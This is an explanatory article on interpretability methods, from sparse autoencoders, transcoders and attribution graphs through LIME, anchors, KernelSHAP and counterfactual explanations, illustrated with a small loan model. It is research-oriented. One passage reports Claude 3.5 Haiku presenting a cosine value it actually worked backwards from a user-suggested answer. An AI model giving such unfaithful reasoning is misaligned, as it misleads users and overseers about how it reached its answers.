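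A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It rewrites the activations a as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁·a + b₁) and â = W₂·z + b₂

Training minimises

||a − â||² + λ · Σ zi

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. In the example above, the autoencoder should rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as a single feature, the second concept, with a strength of about 1. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

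The two parts of the loss conflict, so the autoencoder underestimates how strongly features are active. If the correct strength is 1 and only one feature is active, the loss is (1 − z)² + λ·z, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a penalty that levels off for strongly active features, which should reduce this shrinkage. They trained a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which predicts what a layer of neurons will output instead of copying its activations. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

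Errors of this kind can make a model much less capable. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is old, but it covers only one autoencoder, and tracing a computation through the whole network takes several.

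The features may also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers, such as a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the usual summary measures, so a good score does not prove that a feature reflects something the network learned.

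### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network causes the output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. A common measure is the share of the difference that the copied value restores:

recovery = (patched output − second output) / (first output − second output)

In the loan network, an applicant with a stable income and low debt has h = 1 and a score of 0.9. An applicant with a stable income and high debt has h = 0 and a score of 0.5. Copying h = 1 into the second applicant's run raises the score to 0.8, so the recovery is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. This is the share of low debt's effect that passes through the hidden unit, and the rest comes from debt's direct weight of 0.1.

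The result depends on the pair of inputs. If the second applicant has low debt but no stable income, the same patch raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, a recovery of only 50%.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying h = 1 into either refused application turns it into an approval. Copying h = 0 into the approved application lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6, but the lender still approves it. A researcher who ran only this last test and looked only at decisions would conclude that the hidden unit doesn't matter. Large networks often have several parallel routes to an answer, so blocking one may likewise change nothing.

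Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the network's own computation. But it can create states that the network would never reach by itself, such as h = 1 for an applicant with high debt, and the network may behave unusually in them. Someone still has to choose which of the millions of internal values to patch.

### A traced path from Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs supply candidates by joining features into a path from the input to the output. In a transformer, layers of neurons, called MLP layers, alternate with attention layers. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a graph as follows:

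1. Replace the neurons with transcoder features. Each feature reads the network's state at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.
2. Run the prompt and keep the attention patterns exactly as they were in the original network. Add error terms for everything the features fail to reproduce, so that the final output matches the original.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
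4. Remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

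The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then both activated "say Austin", which promoted the answer. Another connection ran directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas.

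This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output words that were not capitals.

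To swap the middle step, they first made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. The changes inside the model are weaker evidence, because the intervention itself guarantees some of them in the earlier layers.

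Graphs can also reveal a computation that is missing from the model's written reasoning. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate, and multiply it by 5. The prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get this number. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning reached those answers.

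Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Where the graphs fail

Many failures come from attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting part, which is how the model located that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it identified that option.

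Reconstruction errors can hide a computation completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the graph contained almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words. They could see features that led to a refusal but could not trace what had activated them. This is worrying because unusual prompts are often the ones that people most want to investigate.

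The replacement may also compute the right output in a different way from the original. To test this, the researchers made the same small changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers.

People can also misread features. In a study of addition, researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could test every pair of numbers up to 99, whereas nobody can test every possible input for a feature about refusing requests.

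Even correct graphs are hard to combine into a general account. Each one covers a single prompt, and a graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows after the fourth step. The weights between features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle they describe the whole replacement. This worked for addition, where the researchers found, for example, that features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 feed a feature for answers ending in 5. In most other areas, they found the connections hard to understand, partly because many weights are interference and partly because attention carries information by other routes.

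### Single neurons reconsidered

All these feature-based methods rest on the assumption that the network's own neurons are a poor place to start. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared transcoder features with neurons, ignoring weak activations. The features did substantially better on the team's measures of interpretability and reconstruction.

Several studies in 2026 challenged the assumption. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through them. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons.

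Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron first detects one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to architectural problems. With newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

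Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide.

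In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is part of the name of the tool John the Ripper and the name of a Gospel's author.

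In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The study read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it could miss contributions that have no obvious name.

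In November, Goodfire also published measurements to support Cammarata's essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

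*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. These results don't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about the meaning of single neurons, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of that figure.

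In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and wants the same tests run on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The request is reasonable because the transcoders also did badly on a strange prompt, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently on other kinds of text.

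Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need other tools, such as autoencoders, for the information in the residual stream.

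In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons needed no labels or extra training, so they could be useful when labelled examples are scarce.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. The stated reason is that this work has become urgent, not that the old aim is impossible. Researchers can also find out why a model did one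 particular thing without a general account of the whole network.

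## Model-agnostic methods: explaining from inputs and outputs alone

Tracing features inside a network takes access to the network. Someone who can only submit loan applications and see the scores needs another way, and so does anyone who wants to explain a network and a set of boosted trees in the same terms. Model-agnostic methods suit both because they only need to run the model. They share a three-step procedure:

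1. Choose a set of inputs, often by changing some of the values in a real case.
2. Run the model on each input and record the output.
3. Summarise how the outputs depend on the inputs, for instance as a tree, a rule or one number per feature.

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish methods that train a readable model on the black box's predictions from methods that vary the inputs and observe how the predictions change. Their own method, LIME, does both.

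Four queries are enough to show exactly how the loan model uses income and debt. With thirty yes/no features, there would be about a billion different applicants, so a method could try only a small sample, and its explanation would depend on which applicants it tried.

### Growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, the 1995 method of Craven and Shavlik, builds a decision tree that imitates a whole network. An ordinary tree learner soon runs short of data. If every test splits the records evenly, a node four levels down has only a sixteenth of them left. TREPAN can make up new cases whenever it needs more, because the network will classify any input. It works as follows:

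1. Replace the true outcomes in the training data with the network's outputs.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those cases.
3. Generate artificial cases that pass all the tests on the way to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases including the real ones, and run the network on them.
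4. Add the test that best separates the network's classes. A test can combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three".
5. Turn a node into a final leaf once it is very likely that nearly all its cases get the same class. Stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

Under step 2, a leaf that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. It comes before a leaf with 5% of cases and 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

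Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned its trees directly from the data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

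The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree used 10 tests and the C4.5 tree used 155. Unusually, TREPAN's promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network's predictions. It classified promoters fairly well but disagreed with the network on about one case in seven.

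TREPAN generates an artificial case by drawing each feature separately from its values in the training data. For the loan model, x1 and the unused feature x3 therefore differ in about half of the artificial applicants, and the model's scores for those applicants follow x1. This allows TREPAN to distinguish x1 from x3, which a surrogate fitted only to past records cannot do.

### Fitting a line near one case

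A tree with 15 tests cannot describe a large network well everywhere. LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, has a more modest aim. It fits a simple model g that only has to match f near a single input x. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as

explanation(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g) ]

which means the g that makes the bracket as small as possible. L is the error of g near x, πx is the weight that says how much each nearby input counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. When g is a weighted sum, the error and the weights are

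L = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between x and the altered input z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The simplified input z′ is a list of 0s and 1s. For a text, each entry indicates whether a word is kept or removed, so the explanation is given in words even if the network represents each word by hundreds of numbers. For an image, each entry indicates whether a patch is shown or turned grey.

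LIME keeps a random selection of the words or patches, runs the model on what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. It then uses the lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero, to choose a fixed number of words or patches, and fits their final weights by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 altered inputs took under three seconds on a laptop, while one prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

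The loan model is small enough to work through by hand. We can start with the approved applicant, who has a stable income and low debt. If we set σ to about 0.85 in the formula above, each changed feature cuts an input's weight to a quarter.

| Stable income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Score from f | Weight | Score from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.888 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.548 |
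| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.348 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |

The fitted surrogate is g = 0.008 + 0.54·x1 + 0.34·x2, so LIME's attributions are 0.54 for income and 0.34 for debt. The surrogate matches the model closely for the applicant being explained but poorly for the applicant with neither advantage, whose weight in the fit is tiny.

The values depend on the choice of neighbourhood. If all four applicants count equally, income gets 0.45 and debt 0.25, as in the closest weighted sum. As the weight of changed inputs shrinks towards zero, the values approach 0.6 and 0.4, the effects of removing one advantage while keeping the other. In general, if each changed feature multiplies an applicant's weight by w, income gets 0.3 + 0.3/(1 + w) and debt gets 0.1 + 0.3/(1 + w). Nothing in the loan model makes one w correct, so the user has to choose it or accept the software's default, which few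 applicants would know to ask about.

LIME cannot capture some behaviour, whatever the width. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a rule that no set of visible and grey patches can express. If f is strongly nonlinear even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it there either. However, LIME can measure how well g fits f on the sampled inputs and report this to the user.

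### What LIME's first users noticed

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human subjects. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features per case, so they knew which features the explanations should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

They then recruited people without machine learning expertise online to compare two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first had learned from the raw posts and relied on irrelevant features, such as the word "Posting" in the headers. It reached 94.0% accuracy on the usual test set but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites. The second had learned from cleaned posts and reached 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the websites. Although the first classifier had the higher test accuracy, most people who saw explanations of predictions for a few posts correctly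 chose the second. In a follow-up, participants marked words that the first classifier should ignore. After three rounds of under four minutes each, its accuracy on the websites was much higher.

People cannot read an explanation for every post, so the researchers used a greedy procedure to choose which posts to show. At each step, it adds the post whose explanation brings in the most important features not yet shown. The resulting selection covers at least 63% of what the best possible selection would, and it helped participants more than a random selection did.

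The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
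| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These results helped make LIME popular, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had planted a flaw that is easy to see in a picture, and almost half the students suspected it beforehand. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. The students also never received a wrong explanation, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to one.

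### Rules that hold an output in place

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, LIME explains why a network rated "This is not bad" as positive by giving positive weights to both "not" and "bad". A reader could easily conclude that "not" makes a sentence positive, and would then misjudge "This is not good". The weights hold only for sentences close to the original, and the explanation doesn't show how close a sentence must be.

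Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that x meets and that nearly fixes the output, whatever the other features are. Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = share of inputs z satisfying A for which f(z) = f(x)

coverage(A) = share of all inputs that satisfy A

The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. In the "not bad" example, the anchor is that both words occur.

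For the approved loan applicant, "stable income" alone has a precision of 50%, because the lender refuses half the applicants with a stable income. "Low debt" alone also has a precision of 50%. Together, the two conditions have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. For the refused applicant with a stable income and high debt, "high debt" alone has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%.

Checking every rule would take too long, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition per round, keeping the ten most promising rules. It uses most of its queries on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart. Since it estimates precision from samples, there is a small chance that a rule's true precision is below 95%.

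Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output for new cases, or to answer "I don't know". The table shows the results after a single explanation for two models, one that predicted whether someone earns over $50,000 and one that predicted rearrest.

| | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
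| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |

The researchers emphasise that people using anchors were rarely wrong. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 for LIME users. But they answered far less often. For every 100 income cases, LIME users got roughly 61 right and 28 wrong, while anchor users got 43 right and did not answer the rest. On the rearrest task, people who saw one LIME explanation were as precise as those who saw one anchor, and they answered twice as often. After a second explanation, LIME users' precision fell to 72.9%, while anchor users' precision stayed at 95.8%. Anchors are the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

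Anchors are much less useful close to a decision boundary. For one man whose predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation, race and marital status. It correctly shows that almost any change would flip the prediction, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

Precision also depends on how the method fills in the features that are not in the rule. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's own features fixed and copy the rest from a random real record. If the lender tests "x3 = 1 and low debt" this way, half the copied records have an unstable income, and the precision is 50%. If the lender instead looked up past applicants who satisfy the rule, the precision would be 100% and the wrong rule would pass the test.

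### Estimating Shapley values from queries

LIME's values for the loan applicant also fail to add up to the true score of 0.9. They sum to 0.88, or 0.888 with the constant of 0.008. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that this mismatch follows from LIME's choice of weights, and that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values when it uses the weights of their method, KernelSHAP.

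A mask z records which features keep the applicant's values, while the others take values from a baseline or from other records. With d features, of which |z| keep their values, the weight of a mask is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine weighs 0.1, and a mask that keeps five weighs 0.0014, or 70 times less. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full mask. In practice this means that the surrogate must match f exactly at the baseline and at the applicant.

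For the loan model, with the applicant who has neither advantage as the baseline, the two exact matches force the constant to be 0.2 and the two values to add up to 0.7. The masks that keep only one feature have equal weights and scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the regression minimises

(0.3 − income)² + (0.1 − debt)²

subject to income + debt = 0.7. The solution is 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt, the Shapley values. LIME with equal weights gave the same pair, but only because there are two features. With three or more, the two methods usually disagree. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes another difference, which is that LIME cuts numerical columns into ranges first and KernelSHAP does not.

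The regression is exact only if it includes all 2^d masks, so KernelSHAP uses a random sample of them. Running the model on the sampled masks usually takes much longer than solving the regression, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024). If the missing values come from real records, the model must run once per record for each mask, so explaining one applicant with 2,000 masks and 100 records takes 200,000 runs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used 57,000 calls per language model in its main experiment to measure the effects of 100 adjectives in prompts. That allowed only 200 masks per question, which is enough to detect large effects, according to the paper.

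Because the masks are random, two runs can give different values for the same applicant. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the estimation 250 times for a prediction and found that nearly all the error came from this variation rather than bias. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The original method gave no margin of error, but Covert and Lee showed how to estimate one during the run. They suggested stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest values.

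They also found that following every mask with its opposite reduces the variation with little extra computation. If one mask keeps income and replaces debt, the next keeps debt and replaces income. On four data sets, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, or about nine on average. It works because Shapley values depend only on differences between opposite masks. In the loan model, income's value of 0.45 is half the difference between the full and the empty mask (0.35) plus half the difference between the two single-feature masks (0.1). *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property.

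Recent work has improved the estimators. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and gets more accurate values than KernelSHAP, which a recent benchmark had placed among the most accurate methods. Rundel and colleagues use earlier outputs to choose each new pair of masks, so that they query the model where the values are still uncertain. Choosing a pair used to take so long that this was worthwhile only for very slow models, but their version is up to 1,634 times faster than its predecessor. On average, it beats fixed sampling in the same total time when a single run of the model takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough.

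These estimators are hard to check on a large network because nobody can compute the exact values to compare them with. Researchers usually test them on trees or toy networks, and Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verified SHAP* that such results may not carry over. Their algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for a neural network's Shapley values and tightens them step by step. It is a model-oriented method because it works by passing bounds through the network's layers. A lender with access to the weights could use it to check a query-based estimate, but an outside auditor without that access could not.

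### Averages over many cases

Anchors, LIME and KernelSHAP explain one output at a time. To explain the model as a whole, researchers often average a feature's effect over many cases.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one column no longer matches the rest of the row:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling column j − original error

Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common and the scores are the true probabilities of repayment. Shuffling a feature gives half the applicants a different value for it. Shuffling income raises the squared error by 0.1125, shuffling debt raises it by 0.0425, and shuffling x3 doesn't change it.

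Now suppose the lender fits another model, which uses the average of x1 and x3 wherever f uses x1. It gives every past applicant the same score as f does. But when the lender shuffles only x1, the average changes half as much as x1 does, and the error rises by only 0.028. Shuffling only x3 raises the error by the same amount. An analyst ranking the features would now put debt first, although the new model depends on stable income as much as f does. Correlated features can hide one another's importance, and each of ten similar columns may look unimportant when shuffled separately. Shuffling the columns together avoids this problem if the analyst knows which ones belong together.

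Partial dependence shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. The analyst sets feature j to a value v in every record, leaves everything else alone, and averages the outputs:

PDj(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, other features of record i)

The partial dependence for income is 0.25 without a stable income and 0.7 with one. The difference of 0.45 is the average of 0.3 for applicants with high debt and 0.6 for those with low debt, but the plot shows only the average. If a feature raised the prediction for half the applicants and lowered it equally for the other half, its partial dependence would be flat. Drawing one line per applicant reveals these differences.

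Correlated features cause a separate problem. Setting every applicant's age to 20 creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and their scores count as much towards the average as those of realistic cases.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these impossible cases. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. Within each interval, the method takes only the cases that fall there, moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in the model's output. For an age interval of 20 to 25, it sets a 22-year-old's age to 20 and then to 25, but never to 60. Adding up the average changes from left to right gives the curve.

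The difference can be large. Suppose a model multiplies two ratings, a and b, which are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are nearly equal for every applicant.

| Change in a | Partial dependence adds | ALE adds |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

Partial dependence combines low values of a with every value of b, including high values that no applicant with a low value of a has. Accumulated local effects (ALE) uses only the values of b that occur among those applicants, so it correctly shows that raising a has almost no effect for applicants with low ratings.

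However, ALE does not help with x1 and x3. A yes/no feature has only one interval, from 0 to 1, so changing x1 while holding x3 fixed creates an applicant unlike any in the records.

### The smallest change that would help

A refused applicant may care less about shares and averages than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the applicant's own that gets a different decision:

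x* = the closest input to x for which f(x*) ≥ 0.6

The applicant with a stable income and high debt scores 0.5. Low debt would raise the score to 0.9, so the explanation is "you would have been approved with low debt". For the applicant with neither advantage, a stable income alone gives 0.5 and low debt alone gives 0.3, so approval requires both changes. Attributions of 0.45 to stable income and 0.25 to low debt would not show which changes are sufficient.

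Finding a counterfactual can take many queries. With 20 yes/no features there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Numerical features have endless possible values, so a search may miss the smallest change. But one query is enough to confirm that a proposed change works, though not to confirm a surrogate. For example, the wrong x3 rule implies that an applicant with low debt and no stable income should change x3. Running f on that applicant with x3 = 1 shows that this fails, because the output is still 0.3.

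A counterfactual can be correct but useless as advice. An applicant who is told "You would have been approved if you were 15 years younger" cannot act on it, even if it is true of the model. To produce useful advice, the search for counterfactuals has to exclude features that people cannot change and let some others change in only one direction.

A counterfactual explanation also needs a sensible measure of distance. If an applicant could get a loan with either 2,000 dollars more in yearly income or 5,000 dollars less debt, the income change is smaller in dollars, but someone with savings might find it far easier to pay off the debt. Since the lender cannot know everyone's circumstances, offering several counterfactuals is usually more helpful than offering the mathematically closest one.

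Changing one feature can also change others. If an applicant leaves a permanent job for better-paid temporary work to pay off a loan, they gain low debt but lose their stable income, and their score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. To give good advice, the lender needs to know something about how the features affect one another in real life, which it cannot learn by querying f.

Finally, the advice has to stay valid long enough for the applicant to follow it. Paying off a debt may take a year, and by then the lender may have fitted a new model. A counterfactual that scores exactly 0.6 could easily fail under the new model, while one that scores 0.9 is less likely to. Even so, the applicant can rely on the advice only if the lender promises to honour it.

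### Inputs that never occur

All these methods run the model on artificial inputs, except a search restricted to real records. TREPAN mixes values from different people, LIME blanks out parts of photographs, and shuffling a column breaks its links to the other columns. To test an anchor for "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept the image patches in the rule and covered the rest with other pictures. The results included beagles under water and beagles with human bodies, which the network still classified as beagles with over 90% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that these images are unrealistic and that finding good alterations remains difficult for some kinds of data.

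Training barely constrains what a model does with such inputs. Suppose the lender's model also has a step that treats an application as faulty and returns 0 whenever x1 and x3 differ. No past applicant triggered this step. Shuffling either x1 or x3 triggers it for half the records and raises the squared error by 0.149, so permutation importance ranks x3 equal to income and far above debt.

Whether that ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. It is useful to an engineer looking for hidden behaviour, because it shows that the model reacts to x3. But it would mislead a regulator who wants to know what decided last year's applications, because the extra step decided none of them.

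Sarpong and Commey recount the same disagreement among researchers about Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend filling in missing features without regard to the known ones, because taking the known ones into account confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this evaluates the model where no data exist and can give correlated features implausibly large values. Frye and colleagues propose a compromise that allows only realistic combinations of features.

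If x1 and x3 agree in every realistic case, realistic queries can't show which one the model uses, just as the past records couldn't. To find out, the lender has to submit an unrealistic, made-up applicant for whom x1 and x3 differ.

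## Explaining language models that can only be queried

The lender can test the loan model on a made-up applicant by changing an input from 1 to 0 and reading the new score. Language models are harder to test. Suppose the lender pastes each applicant's 20-sentence letter into a language model and asks whether to approve the loan. The model runs on its provider's computers, so the lender sends it a prompt (the input text) through a paid interface and gets back a written reply.

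A language model replies in text rather than numbers, so users cannot subtract one reply from another. Deleting a word from the input can turn a sentence into nonsense or reverse its meaning. Replies are also partly random, so the same input can produce different ones, and every query costs money. Methods for this setting differ in the unit of text they remove, the score they use to compare replies, and the estimator they use to choose which combinations of units to test.

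### What to remove

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes single words or short strings from the prompt. This gives the most detailed explanations but produces the least natural prompts. If an applicant writes "I have never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning and turns evidence for the applicant into evidence against them.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) replace phrases with neutral wording. One of their examples is a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives it a sentiment of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. A neutral version about a "financial statement for this year" gets −0.04. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the time period. The text stays readable, but somebody has to write a neutral version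 of every phrase, and different neutral wording would give different values.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement. They average over every token that could have stood in that position, weighted by how probable the model makes it:

score of a token = log [ P(reply | full prompt) / P(reply | prompt with that token unknown) ]

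This requires the model's probabilities for each token. They are easy to read when a model runs on the user's own computer, but a provider's interface may not return them.

Removing whole sentences is simpler, since a letter usually still makes sense with one sentence missing. It also means testing 20 sentences instead of several hundred words. However, the explanation cannot show which part of a sentence mattered.

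### How to compare two replies

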